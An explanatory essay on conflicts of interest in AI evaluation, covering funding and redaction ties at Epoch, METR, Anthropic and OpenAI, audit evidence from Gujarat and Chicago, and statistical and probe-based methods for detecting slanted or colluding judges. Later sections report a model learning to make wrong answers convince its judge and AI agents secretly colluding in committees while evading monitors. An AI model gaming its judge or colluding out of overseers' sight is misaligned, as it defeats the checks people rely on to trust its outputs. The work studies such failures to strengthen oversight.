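A post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to the funding in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake in not being more transparent. Its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had told some, but not all, of the mathematicians that an AI company was providing money, and it hadn't named the company. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford,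 wrote that six contributors had told her they didn't know OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked. Most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

Epoch explained later that month that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the problem statements and solutions, except for the solutions to about 50 problems, which Epoch planned to withhold. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

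Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. But a developer could benefit from the problems without training on them. It could test ten versions of a model on them, release the one with the highest score, and gain from luck, as a developer does when it runs private trials on Arena.

The held-back solutions allow a check. If a model does much better on problems whose solutions its developer has seen than on the others, and the two sets are equally hard, the developer has probably used the solutions somehow. But 50 problems give a blunt test. For a model that solves 25% overall, the difference between its scores on 250 open problems and 50 held-back ones has a standard error of

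√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) = 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. The gap would have to reach about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the test could miss an advantage that raised the score by a third.

Epoch ran its own test when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the model solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch gave several possible reasons for the difference from OpenAI's 25%. OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and it had tested on an earlier, smaller set of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had shown in December. By publishing the lower score, Epoch showed that it was willing to report a number its funder would not have liked, though the score doesn't prove that anyone cheated in December.

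Besiroglu also promised that Epoch would tell contributors more clearly from the start about funding and access. When Epoch added a harder tier of 50 problems in July 2025, it stated that OpenAI had commissioned them, and it withheld 20 of them from the company. Readers who know about the funding can discount a result, but they need the withheld problems to test it.

### An unpaid assessment with most of the evidence removed

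In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that involved no fee but did involve many of the other ties. METR tests advanced AI systems and reviews what companies claim about the systems' risks. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff tried to establish how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, describes METR's evaluation of Anthropic. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the evaluation from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as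 it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR states on its website that it relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them. It names many of its donors and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. That rule would not by itself exclude a donor who owns shares in such a company.

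Anthropic's control over the evidence matters more here than its tokens do. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

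In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the company made them because publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and reveal commercial secrets. That reason is plausible, but a company could also use it to withhold almost any evidence it found embarrassing, so METR's right to describe the gaps is important.

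In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) writes that one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR answered "No" to a checklist question about whether any evaluator was working for the company at the same time. The answer was literally correct. His link for the claim leads to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks. The possible job could still have influenced the work, and if the evaluator was full-time on a team of that size, they supplied 40% of the labour.

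It's hard to say which verdict Anthropic would have preferred. Rapid acceleration is worrying for safety, and the company's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. But Anthropic also planned to sell shares to the public later that month, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story. Investors might welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

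According to Bot Mutiny, METR's main analysis of benchmark scores put the speed-up at a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. An evaluator who wanted to please somebody could have chosen a method that gave a higher or lower figure without making a false statement. METR published the range, which makes such a choice much easier to notice.

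### METR's record with Anthropic

METR has given Anthropic unwelcome verdicts. In May 2026, it reviewed the section on automated research in one of Anthropic's risk reports and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's criticisms included the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey Anthropic had relied on. In November, Anthropic published METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) alongside the assessment. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. As KSL reported, METR also found that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration.

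Three months after the harsh review in May, Anthropic let METR begin the longer assessment, and it gave METR still more access in October. This is some evidence that an evaluator can publish a critical report and still be invited back. But it is a single case, and METR is probably the best-known evaluator in the field, so dropping it would attract attention. A small, little-known organisation might not be as free to criticise.

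METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment covering several developers, that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected the design of the process. For example, METR offered participants a silent exit and sent them a draft a week before publication, for notice rather than approval. It also left out some supporting details, which it judged irrelevant to its conclusions, without marking every removal.

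If a company quietly leaves an exercise of this kind, the published reports can be misleading as a whole even if every finding is honest. Suppose ten companies join, four would get a bad report, and two of those four leave quietly. Readers then see eight reports, two of them bad, so the rate of bad reports appears to be 25% when it is really 40%. Arena creates the same problem by letting developers withdraw scores.

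### The AEF-1 standard and its gaps

The checklist METR filled in comes from AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a document of about 19 pages. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, publishes it.

The rules that Bak-Coleman quotes require that the company under review has not exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator has clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. A checklist asks about particular conflicts, including equity stakes and staff who work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation.

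Bak-Coleman argues that these questions leave gaps, and he gives the example of an imagined evaluator. This man helps to found an AI company with his sister, using money from their father. He gives his sister his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He fears that he would lose the job and any further invitation if his report were lukewarm, so he writes a favourable one. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the checklist would expose any of this.

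Bak-Coleman's objection to the employment question is the easiest to verify, because the question covers only simultaneous work. Somebody who left the company last month, finished a consulting contract with it last week or is considering its job offer can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals cover a longer period. PNAS, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman names Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and is credited on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist doesn't mention Cunningham's earlier employment.

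The rule on control has a similar weakness, because it covers only control by the company under review. A rival could control the evaluator without breaking this rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose any equity the rival held. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the policies of two American heart associations, which treat a tie to a competing product as relevant and stop panel members with such a tie from voting on the recommendations it affects.

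He also objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, cannot address future access, and allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The objection about future access applies to any disclosure rule, because every evaluator that hopes to work with a company again would have to give the same answer, which would not help readers tell evaluators apart.

In his earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he makes a broader case against the Forum's members. He traces money from billionaires who invest in AI companies to charities and then to evaluators, and notes that staff move between all three. He asks whether the public would trust evaluators of oil companies if they had the same pattern of ties. The comparison is forceful, but the links he maps show opportunity for influence, and he doesn't identify a report that any of them changed.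 He says his point concerns structure and public trust, not individual intentions.

After that post, people involved in the project directed him to AEF-1 as their answer. The standard is also a partial defence against his second post, because its general duty to disclose potential conflicts could cover a job offer or a recent contract, even though the checklist mentions neither. METR seems to have disclosed the job talks anyway. A specific question would still be better, because an evaluator under pressure can more easily overlook a general duty than answer a direct question falsely.

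METR's conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, sets a broader test than the checklist. Staff are to write down every potential conflict and how the person involved contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it all would trust the assessment materially less. This covers job talks, old contracts and family ties. Its weakness is that the evaluator applies the test itself and has something to lose from the answer.

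A longer checklist could fix several of these gaps with little effort:

- Has anyone on the team worked or consulted for the company, or for a competitor, in the past four years?
- Has anyone discussed a job with either since the evaluation was first proposed?
- Which donors hold shares in an AI company, as far as the evaluator can find out?
- What would the free tokens have cost at the public price?
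- Can the company end the evaluator's access early, and has it ever refused an evaluator a second visit?

Disclosure has drawbacks and can backfire, as penalties can, but readers who don't know who pays an evaluator and what else it could gain have no basis for discounting its report.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator works among the company's staff for weeks or months and sees much of what they see. It can therefore catch things the company would never have thought to hand over, but it also depends on the company every day.

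Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team this kind of access. It wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. CNA reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams.

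The publication terms are better than those for the November assessment, which McCandlish described as separate work. In that assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but under the embedded arrangement it can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, METR may also describe the removals and say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

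These terms do not apply to every evaluator. UA.News describes three levels, and METR is so far the only organisation at the top. Evaluators in the middle see less but can publish without approval. Those at the bottom, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them. A reader who sees a favourable review from this level has reason to ask whether the company withheld others.

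METR's two projects also overlapped. Anthropic announced the embedded team on 15 October, while METR was still working on the assessment that ended on 29 October. For at least those two weeks, METR was judging a company that was also giving it the closest access any outside evaluator had there. Nothing suggests that this altered a finding, but the standard checklist does not cover this tie.

The agreements OpenAI signed with four evaluators on 16 November differ widely in what they allow. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, sets out the terms.

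| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Limits or ties |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, and OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks at first, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
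| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms stop OpenAI from quietly deleting a bad finding, but an employee's account that nobody can corroborate would stay out of the report.

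Goodfire has unusual ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in it in April 2025 and that public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over it. thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire isn't desperate to please OpenAI, though OpenAI might bid again. A reader would have to ask about both ties because they create opposing incentives.

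The critics whom thezvi quotes object mainly to the scope. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal messages, can talk to only some employees, and will not check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired consider the plan a retreat from the promise of employee-level access. They may have grievances, but one of them, Mikita Balesni, describes seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. An evaluator that has to keep negotiating for access has a clear reason not to annoy the company.

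### What happened when somebody else chose and paid the auditor

None of these cases can show whether the payer changes the verdict, because nobody knows what the same evaluator would have written without a tie to the payer. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers could change who paid the auditors and measure the actual pollution.

Gujarat requires certain industrial plants to have an annual environmental audit. In the ordinary system, each plant chose its own auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the ordinary system and changed the rules for the rest in four ways:

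1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, set in advance.
3. A separate technical team revisited plants and re-measured about a fifth of the auditors' readings, chosen at random.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings had been.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant. The re-measurements showed that 59% did. So at least 52 of every 100 plants received a false pass. Many false readings were just below the limit, where an auditor would put them to pass a plant while keeping the reading believable.

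Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't have come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. The plants then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because of cuts at the plants that had polluted most. Because plants were assigned to the new rules at random, the rules probably caused both changes.

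The trial tested the rules as a package, so it can't show that payment from a pool would work alone. The re-checks probably contributed a lot, because the chance that somebody checks a false reading rises with each one an auditor submits. If a team re-checks a random fifth of readings, a single false reading has a 20% chance of being checked. With five false readings, the chance that at least one is checked is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%, and with ten it is 89%. In the inequality for shading a verdict, re-checking raises p, the chance of being caught, while random assignment and the fixed fee lower b, the benefit.

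The Gujarat package would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. A second team can measure the same chimney and expect roughly the same number, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is safe. An AI evaluator may also write only one report a year about a company, which leaves few results to check at random. Gujarat had plenty of auditors to assign, while only a few organisations can assess a frontier model.

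| | Gujarat's ordinary audits | Gujarat's new rules | METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | The plant | A lottery | Anthropic invited METR |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool, at a fixed rate | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic |
| Who could re-check the work | The regulator, which rarely did | A separate team, on a random sample | Nobody outside, for the redacted evidence |

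METR's assessment removes the fee, the tie people usually worry about first, but the company still chooses the evaluator and most of the re-checking is lost. The Gujarat trial provides no evidence that removing the fee alone is enough.

### Who would choose the AI auditor

Letting a company choose its evaluator can bias the verdict even when every candidate is honest. Suppose four evaluators differ in strictness, and their verdicts on the same company are normally distributed. A company that knows them well enough to pick the most lenient will, on average, get a verdict about one standard deviation more lenient than the mean (the expected maximum of four draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.03). Choosing among the four at random would remove that advantage without implying that anyone was dishonest.

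As far as Anthropic's description shows, the White House accord of September 2026 lets companies choose their own outside evaluators. Anthropic writes that the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and UA.News lists those signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. A company could therefore choose an evaluator it expects to get along with. OpenAI presented its four agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord, and thezvi finds that claim plausible even though the access falls well short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

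State legislatures have also taken up AI audits, in bills such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. As its author introduced it in 2025, AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency. A register helps a state to identify auditors and exclude dishonest ones, which raises the penalty F for a false report. It doesn't by itself change who picks the auditor or who pays. Anyone reading an audit law can compare it with the Gujarat rules by looking for four provisions:

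- somebody other than the company assigns the auditor, or at least limits how often the company can change it
- the fee doesn't depend on the company's satisfaction
- a second evaluator repeats part of the work, with access to the same confidential evidence
- the auditor's staff can't take a job with the company for some time afterwards

The ordinary audit system in Gujarat would satisfy a law that required only an "independent" audit, because the auditors there were outside firms.

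Payment from a common pool is the part of the Gujarat package that has been proposed most directly for AI. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier AI companies pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic money is unpredictable and too small to support enough evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, would provide the first share of the capital. Pooling the money would end the direct link between a company's fee and the report about that company.

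The industry would still be paying, though, and a body that its members control might favour evaluators that none of them finds troublesome. In Gujarat, the researchers who ran the pool did not answer to the plants. An AI fund could copy that by giving companies no say in which evaluators it pays, and by keeping some money for repeat evaluations that the company under review has not requested. A team repeating METR's evaluation would need to see what Anthropic redacted from the report, under the same duty of confidentiality. It could then say publicly whether it reached the same conclusion, without publishing the evidence.

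## Inferring a slanted verdict from the scores alone

Someone who cannot see a judge's payments, contracts or bets may still have a record of each score, who gave it and who received it. Four patterns in that record can point to a slant, though each can also have innocent causes: wrong verdicts on cases with known answers, scores crowded just above a pass mark, one judge's unusual generosity to one party, and groups of judges who favour each other.

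### Planted items and hidden answer checks

A planted item is a test case with a known answer, mixed unmarked among ordinary cases. Suppose a labelling firm plants 20 comparisons in which company X's answer is clearly worse. Honest raters get about 10% of these wrong, so they choose X about twice. If the firm reviews anyone who chooses X six times or more, it will flag about 1% of honest raters and 98% of raters who are paid to favour X and choose it half the time. It will miss 62% of paid raters who choose X only a quarter of the time.

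Planted items work as a check only if raters can't recognise them, the firm has the answers right, and the items involve the company paying the bribe. A rater bribed by one company can answer every planted item about other companies correctly and look careful. A more serious problem is that planted items need clear answers, while a cautious cheat will slant only the close comparisons. Planted items therefore catch carelessness and crude bribery much better than discreet favouritism.

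A hidden answer check applies the same idea to an AI judge. The judge grades answers without seeing the correct ones, which the tester keeps for comparison. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used this check to track a small language model as it learned from its own grades. The model answered school mathematics problems, judged whether its answers were right, and then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou had it answer without showing its working, so only about one answer in five was correct.

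| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65% | 91% |

The model had learned to make its mistakes more convincing. Even a panel of three judges from different model families, all of which had to agree, accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the inflation disappeared.

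A judge can overstate a model's success by at most the share of answers that are wrong. When the model got 20% of answers right, the limit was 80 percentage points, and Zhou measured an overstatement of 74. When the model could write out its reasoning, it got 84% right, so the limit was 16 points, and the measured overstatement was about 9.

The judge in Zhou's experiment had nothing to gain, so its wrong verdicts didn't come from an incentive. A hidden answer check alone can't distinguish such errors from those caused by an incentive. The tester also has to see whom the errors help, since a careless or gullible judge should err in favour of many parties, and a judge with an incentive mainly in favour of whoever provided it.

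Zhou also found that the judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it first had to commit to its own answer and could accept only a match. It accepted 1.2% of wrong answers this way, compared with 72% when it reworked each problem with the model's answer in view.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, showed the weakness of this remedy in a small experiment with four coding tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. In two runs of one task, 90 and 93 of 96 programs got high scores despite failing hidden tests, and committing first cut both numbers to zero. On another task, where the judge's own solution was wrong, committing first raised the numbers from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75.

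Gozel also ran 16 deliberately broken programs through the hidden tests, and one passed. Two of the 13 hidden tests required something the task description did not ask for. A planted item with a wrong answer does similar harm, because it makes careful raters look dishonest.

### Teachers who altered their pupils' tests

When nobody knows the right verdicts, a tester can look for combinations of oddities that honest work rarely produces. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, did this for the multiple-choice exam that Chicago's public schools gave every year. Some teachers or administrators raised the scores by changing answer sheets or giving pupils the answers. They had every answer that pupils in grades three to seven gave between 1993 and 2000, but no confessions and no access to the answer sheets themselves.

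They looked first for classes whose scores jumped one year and sank back the next, since knowledge that pupils never had can't carry over. They ranked each class by its gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated

fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class with ranks of 0.98 and then 0.05 gets 0.96 + 0.90 = 1.86. If a good teacher produced the same jump and the pupils then ranked slightly above average, at 0.60, the class gets 0.96 + 0.16 = 1.12.

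They also looked for suspicious patterns in the answers: many pupils giving the same answers to a block of consecutive questions, unusually similar answers across the whole test, similarity concentrated in a few questions, and pupils missing easy questions but getting hard ones right.

Unusual score fluctuations and suspicious answers can each arise by luck, but in honest classes the two are nearly unrelated. Suppose that, of 1,000 classes, 5% show unusual fluctuations and 5% show suspicious answers. If the two were unrelated, two or three classes would show both. If 14 do, about 11 of them probably cheated, although we can't tell which 11 from the count. Jacob and Levitt refined this reasoning by measuring the slight relation between the two signs among unsuspicious classes and assuming that it was the same among the most suspicious ones. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in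 4% to 5% of classrooms each year.

To see what the method missed, they altered some answer sheets. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method detected the changes only 4% of the time. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it detected them in fewer than 60% of cases, and in only 34% if the changes were scattered. The method seldom flagged good teachers. A simulated teacher who honestly raised half the class by six questions was flagged as a cheat only 2% of the time.

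In spring 2002, the school district let researchers choose more than 100 classes for a second exam, held a few weeks after the first under conditions that ruled out cheating. The table shows average gains in reading since the previous year, in the exam's own units, except that the figures for the randomly chosen classes combine reading and mathematics.

| Classes | Gain on the first exam | Gain on the second exam |
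|---|---|---|
| Large gain and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without a large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain and normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | 12.2 |

On the retest, the suspected classes lost more than half of their gains, while the classes that seemed to have good teachers kept theirs. This is the most convincing part of the study because Jacob and Levitt had sorted the classes before anybody knew the new scores.

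The cheating also followed the incentive. In 1996 the district began to put schools on probation for low reading scores, and soon afterwards to hold back pupils who scored too low. Estimated cheating then rose in the weakest classes but not in average or strong ones. Somebody who suspects an AI judge or evaluator can likewise check whether the slant in its scores began when it gained a stake in the result.

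### Scores just above a pass mark

A judge who wants a system to pass doesn't need to make it look excellent, and a small lie is easier to defend than a large one. Scores may therefore bunch just above the pass mark, as the Gujarat auditors' readings bunched just below the pollution limit.

Suppose a safety test has a pass mark of 70, and a judge has given 24 scores of 68 or 69 and 60 scores of 70 or 71. If honest scores spread smoothly, roughly half of these 84 should fall on each side. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 7,500 tries.

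The test assumes that nothing else makes honest scores pile up at the pass mark, but several things could. Developers often keep improving a system until it passes and then stop. A conscientious judge may recheck scores just below the mark but not those just above it, which corrects mistakes in only one direction. People also like round numbers, such as 70. The tester can check whether a similar jump appears at 60 and 80, where nothing depends on the score, and whether the bunching moves when the pass mark does.

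The Chicago data contain something close to bunching. The probation rule depended on how many pupils reached the national norm, and Jacob and Levitt found that teachers were most likely to cheat for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles, just below that norm. However, a judge who knows that scores are checked for bunching can avoid detection by awarding 76 instead of 71.

### One judge's excess favour to one party

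Excess favour is how much more generously a judge scores one party than everyone else, compared with other judges who scored the same outputs. Suppose a judge gives laboratory X an average of 78 where other judges give it 70, and gives all other laboratories an average of 66 where other judges give them 65. The judge scores X 8 points higher than other judges do and the other laboratories 1 point higher, so its excess favour towards X is 7 points.

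excess favour = (78 − 70) − (66 − 65) = 7 points

Subtracting the second bracket removes the judge's general leniency, which is worth one point here.

Whether seven points is a lot depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose the gap between this judge's scores and the others' has a standard deviation of 10 points across outputs, and the judge scored 25 outputs from X and 100 from other laboratories. The standard error of the excess is then √(10²/25 + 10²/100) = 2.2 points, so seven points is about 3.1 standard errors. An honest judge would favour a given laboratory by at least that much by chance about once in 1,100 tries.

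A tester who checks 40 judges against 10 laboratories makes 400 comparisons, though, and the chance that at least one honest judge looks this generous to some laboratory is about 30%. To keep that chance near 5%, the tester would have to ignore any excess below about 8.2 points, and would miss the judge in the example.

Even an excess too large for chance may have an innocent cause:

- The judge may have scored X's better outputs. The tester should compare only outputs that the other judges scored too.
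- The judge may like something X does, such as giving long answers. If so, they will also favour long answers from other laboratories.
- The judge may know the field in which X is strong and notice merits that the others miss.
- The judge may use a wider scale. Where the other judges see a gap of five points, from 65 to 70, this one sees 12, from 66 to 78. A judge who stretches every gap like that will also give about 78 to any other laboratory whose outputs usually get 70.
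- The other judges may be the slanted ones, if a rival has paid them to mark X down.
- An AI judge may simply favour the style of its own model family.

The test assumes that most of the other judges are honest. If half of them also add eight points to X's scores, their average for X rises from 70 to 74 and the judge's excess falls from seven points to three. A bought judge can also hide without help from other judges by scoring every laboratory generously. If this judge gave the other laboratories 70 instead of 66, the excess would again be three points. The payer would lose nothing if they only cared whether X passed.

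### Judges who also compete

Some judges have their own work in the contest. Students may grade each other's essays on a curve, for example, or a company's model may help to rank its rivals' models. In *Catch Me if I Can*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2021) designed a test for contests in which each reviewer ranks several rivals' works and an organiser combines the rankings.

When reviewers give scores, they can help themselves by giving everyone the lowest one, which is easy to spot. But some lower a few scores and raise others, so that their averages look normal. With rankings, the best lie depends on the reviewer's own position. A student who wrote the fifth-best essay gains by pushing the fourth-best and sixth-best down the list and a hopeless one up. Another student would have no reason to rank the essays in that order, so the test looks for a link between what reviewers submitted and how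 they ranked the others:

1. Find the place each reviewer's own work took in the final ranking.
2. Subtract the average place it would have taken if that reviewer had ranked the others at random.
3. Add up these differences over all reviewers. Since first place is the lowest number, a negative total means that reviewers tended to help themselves.
4. Pretend that each reviewer wrote some other work, chosen at random from those they didn't review, and recalculate the total. Repeat this, say, 100 times.
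5. Conclude that some reviewers ranked strategically if the real total is lower than about 95% of the pretended ones.

If every reviewer ranked honestly, their own works would not influence their rankings, so the real total should look like any of the pretended ones. Stelmakh and colleagues proved that the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, however the organiser combines the rankings.

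The guarantee needs two assumptions. The organiser must assign works to reviewers at random, but conferences that match papers to experts don't do this. Honest reviewers' quirks must also be unrelated to their own work, which isn't the case if, for example, people sincerely prefer essays written like theirs.

To measure detection, Stelmakh and colleagues had 55 people from a graduate course on AI play a game with 20 hypothetical works, in which their task was to manipulate their rankings. In the first four rounds, the other players were programs that ranked honestly. The test detected manipulation in 61%, 57%, 87% and 100% of cases in those rounds when it had a set of honest rankings for comparison. In the fifth round, the participants played against each other and the rate fell to 9%, which Stelmakh and colleagues attributed mostly to an unlucky assignment of works. Without the honest rankings,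 the rate never exceeded 17%.

The test also misses manipulation that fails to help the manipulator. Because it combines results from the whole group, it can show that some reviewers cheated but not which ones.

### Closed circles of mutual favour

Two judges who compete can also trade favours. Suppose 50 judges all have work under review, and luck alone gives each judge a 1% chance of showing strong excess favour to any other. There are 2,450 ordered pairs of judge and recipient, so about 25 one-way cases will turn up by chance. But if chance favour in one direction is independent of chance favour in the other, the expected number of pairs who strongly favour each other is only 1,225 × 0.01² = 0.12. A tester who finds three such pairs has good reason to suspect something other than luck, though it may be shared taste, because specialists in the same small field often admire each other's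 work.

The best evidence on finding collusion rings comes from computer science conferences, where reviewers are often also authors. Before the organisers assign papers, reviewers bid on those they would like to review, and members of a ring bid on each other's papers. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, tested whether anyone could spot such rings from bids and authorship alone. The bids show who wants to review whose papers, but not what scores they would give.

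They used bids from a real AI conference with 526 papers and a partly artificial set with 2,446. They added rings of various sizes and ran several algorithms that look for groups with unusually dense mutual bidding, including one that had found fake followers on Twitter.

When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, no algorithm named a group that overlapped with the real ring by more than 31% on average. Overlap is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either, so an algorithm that names 14 people, including six of the ten colluders, scores 6/18, or 33%. The algorithms failed even though no honest group of ten at the real conference bid so densely. They had to compare groups of different sizes, and often chose a larger group of honest people who bid less densely on each other's papers. Larger rings were easier to find.

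Collusion rings could still go undetected while getting a member assigned to review up to 30% of their papers at the real conference and 24% in the larger set. Up to 54% of members at the conference and 35% in the larger set had at least one paper reviewed by a fellow colluder.

These rings were simulated, and nobody knows how real colluders bid. Jecmen and colleagues also assumed that everyone in the original data was honest. Review scores would give an investigator more evidence, but small groups of honest specialists could still look like rings. Some conferences instead prevent the simplest trades. In 2021 the AI conference AAAI stopped assigning pairs of reviewers to each other's papers.

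### Reading collusion from a model's internal activity

When the judges are AI models, whoever runs them can also examine the numbers they compute while writing. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise a state, such as lying, from these numbers. Earlier studies reported probes that distinguished colluding AI agents from honest ones almost perfectly. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that much of this success came from flaws in the tests.

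Mohsin and Rahman set up committees of three to eight copies of a language model, which discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options. The evidence supported one option, but in some committees one or more members had secret instructions to push the other without anyone noticing. Mohsin and Rahman compared 1,000 attempts at collusion with 1,900 committees in which nobody colluded.

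Their main measure is the share of attempts a monitor catches when it wrongly flags 1% of innocent committees. They also report how often it ranks a colluder above an innocent agent. They found three pitfalls.

The first is scoring the committee after it has voted. A rule that only checked whether anybody had voted for the colluders' option ranked committees with successful colluders as more suspicious than innocent ones 99% of the time, but it detected nothing before the vote. A monitor tested this way may only be detecting the result of the collusion.

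A monitor may also react to the secret instructions rather than to an agent's decision to follow them. Earlier tests could not separate the two because every agent with secret instructions colluded. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions and refused. An earlier probe design ranked colluders above these refusers 46% of the time, no better than chance. Their own improved probe ranked them correctly every time at first, but only 61% of the time when they removed the instructions from the text the model was processing.

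The last pitfall is comparing a probe with monitors that read only the public discussion, because the probe may do better only by having access to more information. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the secret goal before the vote, so such a monitor had little to find. Even the best reader of public positions that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

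Some signal remained under these controls. The researchers gave agents identical instructions, let each one choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on their choices. At a 1% false alarm rate, the probe caught 45% of the collusion attempts, and at 0.1% it caught 24%. It was most often wrong about agents that coordinated privately for honest reasons.

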